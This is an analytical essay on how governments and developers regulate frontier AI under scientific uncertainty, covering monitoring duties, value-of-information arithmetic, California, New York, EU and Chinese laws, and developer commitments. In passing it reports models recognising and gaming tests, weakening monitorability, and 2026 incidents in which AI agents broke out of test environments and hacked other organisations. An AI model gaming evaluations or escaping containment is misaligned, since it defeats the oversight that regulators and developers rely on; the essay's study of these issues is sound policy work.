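Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, argument for postponing substantive regulation. They think "the exact opposite applies" to process regulation, because it helps produce that understanding.

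If the threat is serious and the measure cost-effective, Principle 15 rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay, whether the measure is a ban or a reporting duty. Casper and colleagues are more willing to accept uncertainty as a reason for delaying a ban than the norm allows, so their preference for monitoring must have another basis.

The two kinds of rule also overlap in practice. A licensing law is substantive because it bars a company from releasing a model without approval, but the conditions for approval may all concern process, such as which tests the company ran.

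Casper and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that evidence will emerge by itself, which makes waiting for it more of a problem. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit. Some effects are also much easier to study than others. Researchers can usually spot a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people and train it not to make them, but subtler biases remain after the training.

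A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and that record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. In the timing inequality, E may stay long while nobody has to produce evidence.

### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for regulators. None depends on a particular risk, so a government could adopt them all without deciding which dangers are real. They fall into four groups:

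| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| A public body | An institute that researches risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice |
| Documents from developers | Registration of frontier systems; intended uses and basic facts such as scale; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks to society; reports on use after release; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
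| Scrutiny of the documents | Redacted copies for the public and full copies for the authorities; a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other sources of evidence | Labels on AI-generated content; protection and incentives for whistleblowers; reports of substantial incidents |

Most of the documents commit a developer to very little. Under the objective on shutdown procedures, for instance, a company would have to record whether it has any, so a company with none could comply by saying so. Casper and colleagues expect scrutiny to lead developers to take more precautions. If a court can compare one developer's precautions with its competitors', the developer has a reason to match the best of them, and it can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

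Labels on AI-generated content fit the list least well. They help investigators trace fake images, but regulators can learn almost nothing from them about the next frontier model's capabilities.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list. Counting their entries gives:

| Jurisdiction | In full | In part | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
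| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Only the EU required reports on how models were used after release. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none gave courts the power to compare documents. The two American proposals, on registering models and reporting computing power, looked unlikely to survive, because they stemmed from an executive order that President Trump had revoked the month before.

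These figures describe one point in time, and some governments have since enacted reporting duties. They also count rules and don't measure how much anyone learns from them. Britain met only one objective, but it did so with a state institute that tests frontier models, and such an institute may discover more than a government would learn by collecting several forms and leaving them unread.

### Burden and creep

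Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that 15 objectives would overburden developers by arguing that process rules are generally far less burdensome than substantive ones. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments and releasing models in stages.

This reply is convincing for the largest companies, but less so for a smaller developer that has made no such commitments and has no compliance department. A law that requires what companies already do also burdens them less but will reveal little new information. It can, however, make those practices more reliable. A study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Outsiders have so far done little to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

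The objection that light duties lead to heavy ones is stronger once courts are involved. Casper and colleagues concede that both regulation and liability do expand over time and that this can harm industry. Their reply about persuading legislators does not cover liability, because a court that compares documents can make a company liable without any new legislation. A developer might then change its product to look careful beside its competitors, which costs much more than filling in a form. Casper and colleagues want this change, and it may be a good one, but they can't count it as a benefit of the rules and leave it out of the burden. Their description of the downside as "practically negligible" fits registration better than it fits the whole list.

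### Where former opponents now agree

Around the time he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to help California work out an approach to AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill. It quotes Bengio's statement of the evidence dilemma and proposes what it calls evidence-generating policy in response.

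They begin with how little developers disclose. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average scores for openness of 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks, and 15% on their models' effects on society. They want companies to publish more on all three, and often prefer publication to confidential reports because journalists, academics and citizens are frequently the first to notice a technology's harms. For models that anyone can download, they suggest collecting figures from the websites that host the files, since the developer may not know who is using them.

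*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls its approach "trust but verify". Regulators should use developers' expertise, since developers know their technology best, but someone independent has to be able to check their claims. Transparency is therefore only a means to accountability and is often insufficient by itself. The report adds three supports: whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release.

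In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani made similar recommendations with the same sixteen co-authors with whom he had asked for a high evidentiary standard in 2024. Chayes, Cuéllar and another contributor to the California report joined them. They wanted governments to require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. To find out how strong a model's safeguards are, researchers have to try to bypass them, but many companies' terms of service forbid users to do so.

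They also wanted governments to collect reports of harm after release, but noted that nobody had yet settled who must report, what counts as a reportable event, or who needs to be told. American cybersecurity has a precedent in the incident database that a federal agency already runs under a 2022 law.

This brings the former critics of early regulation close to Casper and colleagues, who had accused them five months earlier of asking for evidence in terms too vague to act on. Both groups now want disclosure, outside testing and incident reports. But Casper and colleagues would let governments require independent assessments, whereas Bommasani and his co-authors asked only for incentives to test models before release. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor later worked in the same writing group under Bengio and colleagues, though the resulting document recommends no policy, so it shows agreement about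 evidence more than about law.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the co-authors in July 2025, holds that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions. Evidently, people who believe the information would be useful can support monitoring without agreeing on a probability of extinction, or even on whether such a probability means anything.

### The missing premise

The norm does not supply that belief. It forbids an official to argue that regulators know too little and should therefore wait. If a court excludes a witness for the defence, the prosecution still has to prove its case, and in the same way monitoring still needs an argument in its favour after the norm has excluded one against it. Written out in full, the argument is:

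1. Regulators know too little about the risks of frontier AI.
2. Process regulation would give them more information.
3. The information would be worth more than it costs.
4. So governments should adopt process regulation.

Casper and colleagues argue at length for the first two premises. They support the third mainly by comparing a little extra paperwork with a long list of risks to society. But registering a model does not remove those risks, so the paperwork should be compared with the harm that people would prevent because they had the information. The amount prevented may be small even if the risks are enormous.

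A doctor faces the same question when deciding whether to order a blood test. She may be very unsure which of two viruses a patient has, but if the treatment is the same for both, the test is a waste of money. Her uncertainty makes the test worth considering, but it is worth ordering only if some result would change what she does.

### The value of information

Decision theorists can state this exactly. Let L(a, r) be the loss from option a when the state of the risk is r, either real or not. A regulator who decides now chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. A regulator who first reads a report x can choose afterwards, and may choose differently depending on what it contains. The value of the information is the difference between the two expected losses:

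V = min<sub>a</sub> E[L(a, r)] − E<sub>x</sub>[ min<sub>a</sub> E[L(a, r) | x] ]

Monitoring pays if V is greater than the cost of obtaining the report, including any harm that happens in the meantime.

If licensing and waiting are the only options kept from the original loss table, and the probability p that the risk is real is 0.25, waiting has an expected loss of 25 and licensing 32.5. A regulator who decides now will therefore wait. If she first learned from a perfect report whether the risk was real, she would license if it was, losing 40, and wait if it was not, losing nothing. Her expected loss would fall to 10, so the report would be worth 15, the most any report could be worth to her.

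Real reports make mistakes. Here are three, described by how often they sound an alarm when the risk is real and when it is not:

| Alarm if real | Alarm if not real | p after an alarm | p after no alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.07 | 9.75 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |

Licensing is better than waiting once p exceeds 1/3. The second report can raise p above 1/3, so it can change the regulator's decision. The third report moves p slightly in the right direction, but it has no value to her because she would wait whatever its result.

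More uncertainty does not always make information more valuable, either. A perfect report is worth 15 when p is 0.25, 20 when p is 1/3, and 15 again when p is 0.5. In this example, the report is worth most at 1/3, where the regulator is undecided between her options, even though she is most unsure about the facts at 0.5. The first premise of the argument for monitoring is therefore not enough to establish the third.

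### Tests that regulators trust too much

The third premise has to hold for the evidence that monitoring now produces, much of which comes from tests. The evaluation gap between tests and real use makes test results unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

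A poor test is harmless if the regulator knows it is poor, because she can ignore it, so V is at worst zero. The evaluation gap is a problem because she may not know that a test is poor.

Suppose the regulator puts p at 0.5. Without a test she would license, with an expected loss of 35. Instead, she uses a test that she believes catches 90% of real dangers and gives false alarms in 5% of safe cases. After a clean result she lowers p to about 0.095 and waits. But the test catches only 30% of real dangers, so she should have lowered p only to about 0.42, which is still high enough to license. Her expected loss with the test is 41.75, so she would have done better without it, even if it had been free.

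Benchmarks often overstate what a system can do in practice, so a regulator who takes them at face value may make the opposite mistake and require a license for a harmless system.

Supporters of monitoring can fairly reply that it involves more than tests. Incident reports and whistleblowers describe what happens outside the laboratory, where a model's ability to recognise a test makes no difference. These sources help much less with a catastrophe that happens only once.

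An inconclusive test can also be valuable if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. The developers that added safeguards after inconclusive tests in 2025 did so because they had published commitments that tied safeguards to such results. Bommasani and his co-authors had proposed a similar blueprint for governments in 2024. They point out that people who disagree about when certain evidence will appear can still agree in advance on the response. In the formula, such a rule raises V by making a result more likely to change the decision.

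There is no direct evidence yet that the benefits of reporting laws outweigh their burdens. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to say in detail how the new transparency requirements will affect companies' practices or the risks.

### What outsiders learned at Anthropic

The closest thing to a trial of strong monitoring is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models. METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of any increase came from using AI to do AI research. This matters for the evidence dilemma because faster progress leaves less time to respond.

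Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe how Anthropic invited the researchers to spend about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Their best guess was that AI accounted for much of the change, and they were confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. But they warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks that are harder to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest figures look better by comparison.

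The assessors also corrected Anthropic's own account. Chan and Huamani quote the assessors' view that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator who had read only the company's report would have missed this, which favours independent assessments over internal ones and gives some support to the third premise.

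However, other people could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The assessors found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and much of the worry about the coming year depends on that conclusion.

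If a regulator trusts the assessors, their conclusions in the published version may be enough to change her decision. Otherwise, she has only fragments to go on, and they will barely change her estimate of the risk.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company has a commercial interest in keeping such secrets, but its reason also has some merit. If publishing the information helped other developers speed up too, it would worsen the problem it was supposed to reveal, and that harm should be weighed against the benefits of disclosure. The California experts had already named security and competition as the main arguments against transparency.

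The 15 objectives allow for this by giving the public redacted documents and the authorities complete ones. Mowshowitz wants something similar in this case and thinks Congress should see the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic took part voluntarily and controlled what became public, so the episode shows what monitoring produces on a developer's terms, and a law could set different ones. The third premise looks plausible if a law gives officials the unredacted evidence and people who can understand it, but is doubtful if the law yields only what a company is willing to publish.

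### When monitoring is never the best option

The original loss table assumed that monitoring works fairly well, preventing 45 of the 100 in harm. Now suppose that the reports leave out what matters, or that the models pass tests they should have failed, and monitoring prevents only 10:

| Option | Loss if the risk is real | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 40 | 30 |
| Monitoring | 95 | 5 |
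| Waiting | 100 | 0 |

The expected losses are 30 + 10p for licensing, 5 + 90p for monitoring and 100p for waiting. Monitoring beats waiting only if p is above 1/2, and beats licensing only if p is below 5/16. No probability satisfies both conditions, so monitoring never has the lowest expected loss. Waiting is best if p is below 1/3, and licensing is best if p is above 1/3.

The regulator who minimises her greatest regret also switches from monitoring to licensing, because the greatest regrets are now 30 for licensing, 55 for monitoring and 60 for waiting. The regulator who uses maximin chooses licensing on both tables.

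Monitoring is worth choosing only if its reports are good, even though it tends to look like a compromise for people who can't agree. When the reports are poor, either waiting or licensing is always a better option, and a regulator has to choose between them on the evidence she already has. Kaivanto's amber range shrinks for the same reason when scientists cannot tell harmful innovations from harmless ones. So a critic who says that AI tests are worthless has an argument against monitoring, but not yet a reason to wait. If she also thinks that p is 0.4, her argument leads to licensing.

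Monitoring has its best chance of outperforming both waiting and licensing at a probability of 1/3, where those two options tie. At that probability, it must prevent more than three times its cost in harm, so a monitoring duty that costs 5 must prevent more than 15 of the harm.

A cheaper duty can be worthwhile even with much weaker information. If simple registration costs 1 and prevents a loss of 4, it has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.25 and about 0.34. That range is narrow, but the more expensive programme that prevented a loss of 10 had no such range. The claim that uncertainty favours monitoring is therefore safest for the least burdensome of the 15 objectives. Independent assessments cost more and are justified only if their findings change what a government does.

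## What have governments and developers chosen, and on what grounds?

American states have so far chosen fairly cheap monitoring. The EU has added powers to intervene, and China comes closest to licensing. The argumentative norm could have produced these decisions if the ordinary reasons that decision-makers gave in public, such as low cost or useful information, support them once we set aside the objection that nobody has proved the danger. If a decision also depends on somebody having to prove safety, it required a stronger rule.

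| Jurisdiction | Law | Status in December 2026 | What a large developer must do by the time of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, and file a statement of ownership and contacts |
| European Union | AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks |
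| China | Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Complete a security assessment and a filing, if the service could influence public opinion |

### California: reports instead of proof

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but none needs the state's approval to release a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

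California's legislature gave its reasons in the first section of SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It found that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. As evidence, it cited the California expert report and testimony from its own hearings. It did not claim that any model had caused such a catastrophe. It argued that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and that the government needed "timely and accurate information".

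The norm is enough for this decision because it answers the objection that the danger is unproven, and the legislature's case for better information provides the remaining justification. Nobody has to show that a model is safe. The legislature still had to believe that the information would be worth its cost, and its findings include no estimate of the information's value or cost.

SB 53 also uses an idea from opponents of early regulation. Casado wanted the US to understand the marginal risks of AI before it made new rules. California instead wrote marginal risk into the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. To limit entrenchment, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review recent evidence every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend whether to change which models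 and developers the law covers. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold will stay until the legislature acts.

California chose to wait before passing further legislation on smaller companies' models. The legislature found that these models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", but it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. The norm allows this argument because it is about the cost of regulation.

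California's law is meant to supply early evidence, but its definition of a critical safety incident is a weakness. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If a breach like that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the law requires a report only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both companies disclosed their breaches, but another company might not disclose a similar one. The law partly compensates by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of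 catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to the state. A regulator could therefore face much the same problem as readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### New York: the same findings with less evidence

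Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York followed it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act differs from California's law mainly in that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, a state regulator can make further rules, and there are no whistleblower protections. On 17 November, the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit, and large developers could already register by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

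The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went beyond monitoring and would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version contains no such prohibition. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection is permissible under every reading of the norm because it concerned the measure rather than the evidence of danger.

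The findings in the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeat California's almost word for word, including the benefits of AI for wildfire forecasting. But they omit the expert report, the hearings, and the examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They keep the statement that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks but give no reasons for that concern. The norm cannot substitute for those reasons, because somebody has to establish that there is a threat before it applies.

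New York's legislators could have cited California's evidence. As Randall argued, weaker evidence can justify a measure that is likely to produce more. A heavier law would need a better case. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a proposed second version of the act would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use. The audits would still be monitoring, but a limit on computing power would be substantive regulation, which a statement that people are concerned would hardly justify.

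The existing act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. According to New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the statement mainly has to identify the company, its addresses, its owners and people whom officials can contact. The clause resembles licensing but amounts to registration, because the maker of a dangerous model can supply this information as easily as any other developer.

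Illinois has also enacted a frontier law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The think tank considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, an argument that doesn't depend on proof of danger.

### The federal case against state laws

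On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of avoiding "50 discordant State ones". These arguments concern cost and uniformity, so they satisfy the norm under all three readings.

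They support having a single national law, but they don't support having no law at all. New York lets its regulator accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but Davis Polk noted after the final signing that no such standard existed. If federal agencies defeated the state laws before Congress or a federal regulator replaced them, the result would be a wait for new rules. To justify that wait, officials would also have to argue that conflicting state rules do more harm than a gap in reporting.

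The premise is doubtful for frontier models. New York rewrote its act to match California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same list of documents. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California compliance work. The premise may be stronger for other kinds of AI law, where states have agreed less.

### The EU: monitoring with powers to intervene

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55* requires the developers of these models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that developers must notify the Commission, mitigate risks and report incidents.

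The definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so the duties apply before any harm occurs. The legislators gave their grounds in the act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding. Recital 110 lists the dangers they had in mind, including help with weapons and problems of control. It says that "international approaches" had identified these dangers but cites no particular study. The norm is enough to support duties to test and report on this basis, for the same reason as in California.

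Other provisions of the Act put burdens of proof on developers. A company whose model crosses the computing threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate this, and the Commission can reject the argument. A company that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". These provisions require a company to prove that the duties do not apply to it or that it has met them, but not that its model is safe.

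The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a burden-shifting rule. Its chapter on safety and security invokes the precautionary principle by name for systemic risks where scientific data do not yet allow a full assessment. Developers who sign that chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. An argumentative norm would not require this, but the developers make the determination themselves.

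Article 93 sets a different standard for the Commission, which can request mitigation when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This fits the two-sided reading well, because the Commission doesn't need proof of danger but does need more than a lack of proof of safety. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where that is "necessary and appropriate".

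The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the summer's breaches were their first test. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, and that fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

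The AI Act exempts research, and the breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the act covered the breaches. The Commission can argue from the text that it does, since Article 55 covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption applies, European monitoring will begin only when a model goes on the market, even though the clearest warnings of 2026 came from inside laboratories.

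### China: approval before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, and the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the filing before the service opens to the public.

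Under a 2024 technical standard, providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a random sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Under this system, a company must show that its service meets a set standard before launch. This is a burden-shifting rule that the state enforces through what amounts to a licence, and an argumentative norm could not have produced it. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state, along with discrimination, false information and other harms. These grounds differ from those of the evidence dilemma, because officials do not need new science to know that a chatbot can produce forbidden text.

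The system also does not cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. It applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without an assessment under these rules. A regulator concerned about loss of control or stolen model weights would want to examine models earlier, during training and internal use.

China's experience weakens the objection that a licensing authority would have to block everything. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing. Approval on this scale is possible because companies can measure what the standard requires, such as the share of questions a model refuses. Nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so the Chinese example leaves open whether officials could run an approval system for catastrophic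 risks.

### The biological safeguards of 2025

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not determined whether the model had crossed the danger threshold in its safety policy. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had with earlier models. It added filters for weapons-related questions and answers, and strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology under its own safety framework. It acknowledged in the agent's system card, which describes the company's tests, that it had no definitive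 evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The norm would have barred either company from arguing that it could omit the safeguards because nobody had proved the danger, but it would not have required them to add any. They could have complied and still left the filters out for another reason, such as that filters sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists.

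A rule that requires safeguards when tests "could not rule out" a danger leaves the developer less room for choice. The developer can avoid the safeguards only by producing evidence that the model lacks the capability. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has set its own standard of proof, and goes beyond the norm on all three readings.

The two-sided reading would even forbid such a rule if its only support were the lack of proof of safety. But Anthropic could also point to steady improvement in its models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The safeguards were also narrow, so a mistake would mostly inconvenience a small group of users. Applying the same trigger to the release of the model itself would have required much stronger reasons.

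As models get better at recognising tests, developers will find it harder to rule anything out, so a "could not rule out" trigger will apply to more and more models, including harmless ones. Developers can probably accept this if the trigger only requires them to add filters. But a government that made release depend on the same standard might unintentionally ban frontier models.

### Google DeepMind's answer to the dilemma

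In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* how Google DeepMind intended to avoid severe harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They wrote that severe harms "necessarily require a precautionary approach" and therefore create an evidence dilemma, because developers must research and prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind the risk. They wanted to anticipate risks "even before they start to appear likely", rather than wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them.

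This is more than the norm requires. The norm would let a developer put off such research because of its cost, whereas Shah and colleagues argued for starting early because doing so leads to a better-informed strategy. Early research is also a relatively safe precaution. If the danger never appears, the company has wasted some researchers' time but not withheld a useful product.

Even so, they left "even more speculative risks" to future research and prioritized dangers where they could foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise. The topics they set aside included goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time, and new dangers from superintelligence.

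The norm permits this delay. Their stated reason is roughly that they can't yet design a safeguard against something they can't describe, which denies condition (b), that a cost-effective measure exists. The norm would forbid the delay if they had deferred those risks only because nobody had proved them. Which risks get deferred also depends heavily on which threats people consider plausible, and others might put superintelligence at the top of the list.

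The case for this deferral depends on Shah and colleagues' assumption that capabilities will not jump far ahead when developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. If that holds, researchers can plan for the next few steps and leave more powerful systems for later. But the assumption does not rule out rapid progress in calendar time. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that AI would automate AI research and leave "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems.

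The condition for safe waiting, E + R < H, is measured in calendar time. Suppose a deferred risk is three steps of progress away and researchers need 12 months to prepare for it. If each step takes eight months, they have 24 months and can wait a year before they start. If AI research speeds up and each step takes three months, they have nine months, which is too few even if they start today, although progress is equally continuous in both cases. Shah and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that AI could do more of the safety work, which would shorten R, but researchers would then have to rely on the systems whose safety is in question.

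They were also less clear about who bears the burden of proof for misuse. At one point they wrote that Google DeepMind checks for dangerous capabilities and introduces mitigations only if it finds such capabilities. Elsewhere they described a safety case based on inability, which uses test results to justify the claim that a model cannot cause the harm. These rules differ when a test is inconclusive, because the company has not found a dangerous capability but also cannot show that the model is unable to cause the harm.

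Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability found | 10 | 0 |
| Inconclusive | 9 | 24 |
| Capability ruled out | 1 | 56 |

If the company adds safeguards only when it finds the capability, it protects 10 models and releases 10 dangerous ones without protection. If it adds them unless it can rule the capability out, it protects 43 models and misses only one dangerous one, but 24 of the protected models are harmless and do not need safeguards. The stricter rule therefore requires 33 more sets of safeguards to protect nine more dangerous models. If the safeguards work, this is worthwhile whenever the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them is more than about 3.7 times the loss from adding one set. Help with biological weapons easily meets this condition.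 A company can therefore justify a burden-shifting trigger by comparing expected losses, but the norm would not have led the company to adopt it.

### If-then commitments

Developers' policies in 2025 were mostly if-then commitments. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and some developers also promise to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this general kind that year, according to Bengio and colleagues, who note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

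The conditional commitments are an attempt to escape the evidence dilemma by letting people agree on a response without agreeing on whether the danger will ever arrive. Sceptics give up little by signing, since they expect the condition never to be met. This approach avoids imposing expensive safeguards too early or leaving the debate about how to respond until after the danger has appeared.

In the waiting condition, the commitments shorten R but do not change E. Suppose a series of models enables serious misuse from month 12. Tests establish the dangerous capability in month 14, and the safeguards take three months to install. Without a commitment, the developer first spends six months arguing about what to do, and the safeguards are ready in month 23. With a commitment, they are ready in month 17, still five months after serious misuse becomes possible.

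A developer can fix this only by choosing a trigger that needs less evidence:

| Trigger | Fires in month | Safeguards ready in month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody has misused a model | 18 | 21 | The harm has already happened |
| Tests find the capability | 14 | 17 | Tests may find it too late |
| Tests can no longer rule it out | 8 | 11 | Poor tests make it fire for harmless models |
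| The developer expects it | 5 | 8 | The forecast may be wrong |

Only the last two triggers come before the deadline, and both bring back some of the disagreement that the commitment was supposed to avoid. A sceptic who would promise to act on a proven capability may refuse to promise to act on an inconclusive test or a forecast. If-then commitments therefore work best for dangers that tests reveal early and clearly. For loss of control, conclusive evidence might not appear until control is lost, so a commitment triggered only by such evidence is no better than no commitment.

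Developers also set their own thresholds. California now requires large developers to describe their thresholds and follow their own frameworks. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, when its attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws make voluntary promises enforceable. But neither state sets the thresholds, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little in its framework. It may also change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

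### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic has acted on both observed and expected capabilities. In April 2026 it restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before others gained similar tools.

This was the strongest restriction among the developers' decisions described here, but Anthropic did not need the norm or a burden-shifting rule to justify it. Anthropic relied on a positive finding about what the model could do, the kind of argument Karnofsky made about biological weapons.

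The restriction was also easy to reverse. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given defenders about two months. In effect, the company had run a small licensing system as both applicant and authority, and its decision bound no other developer.

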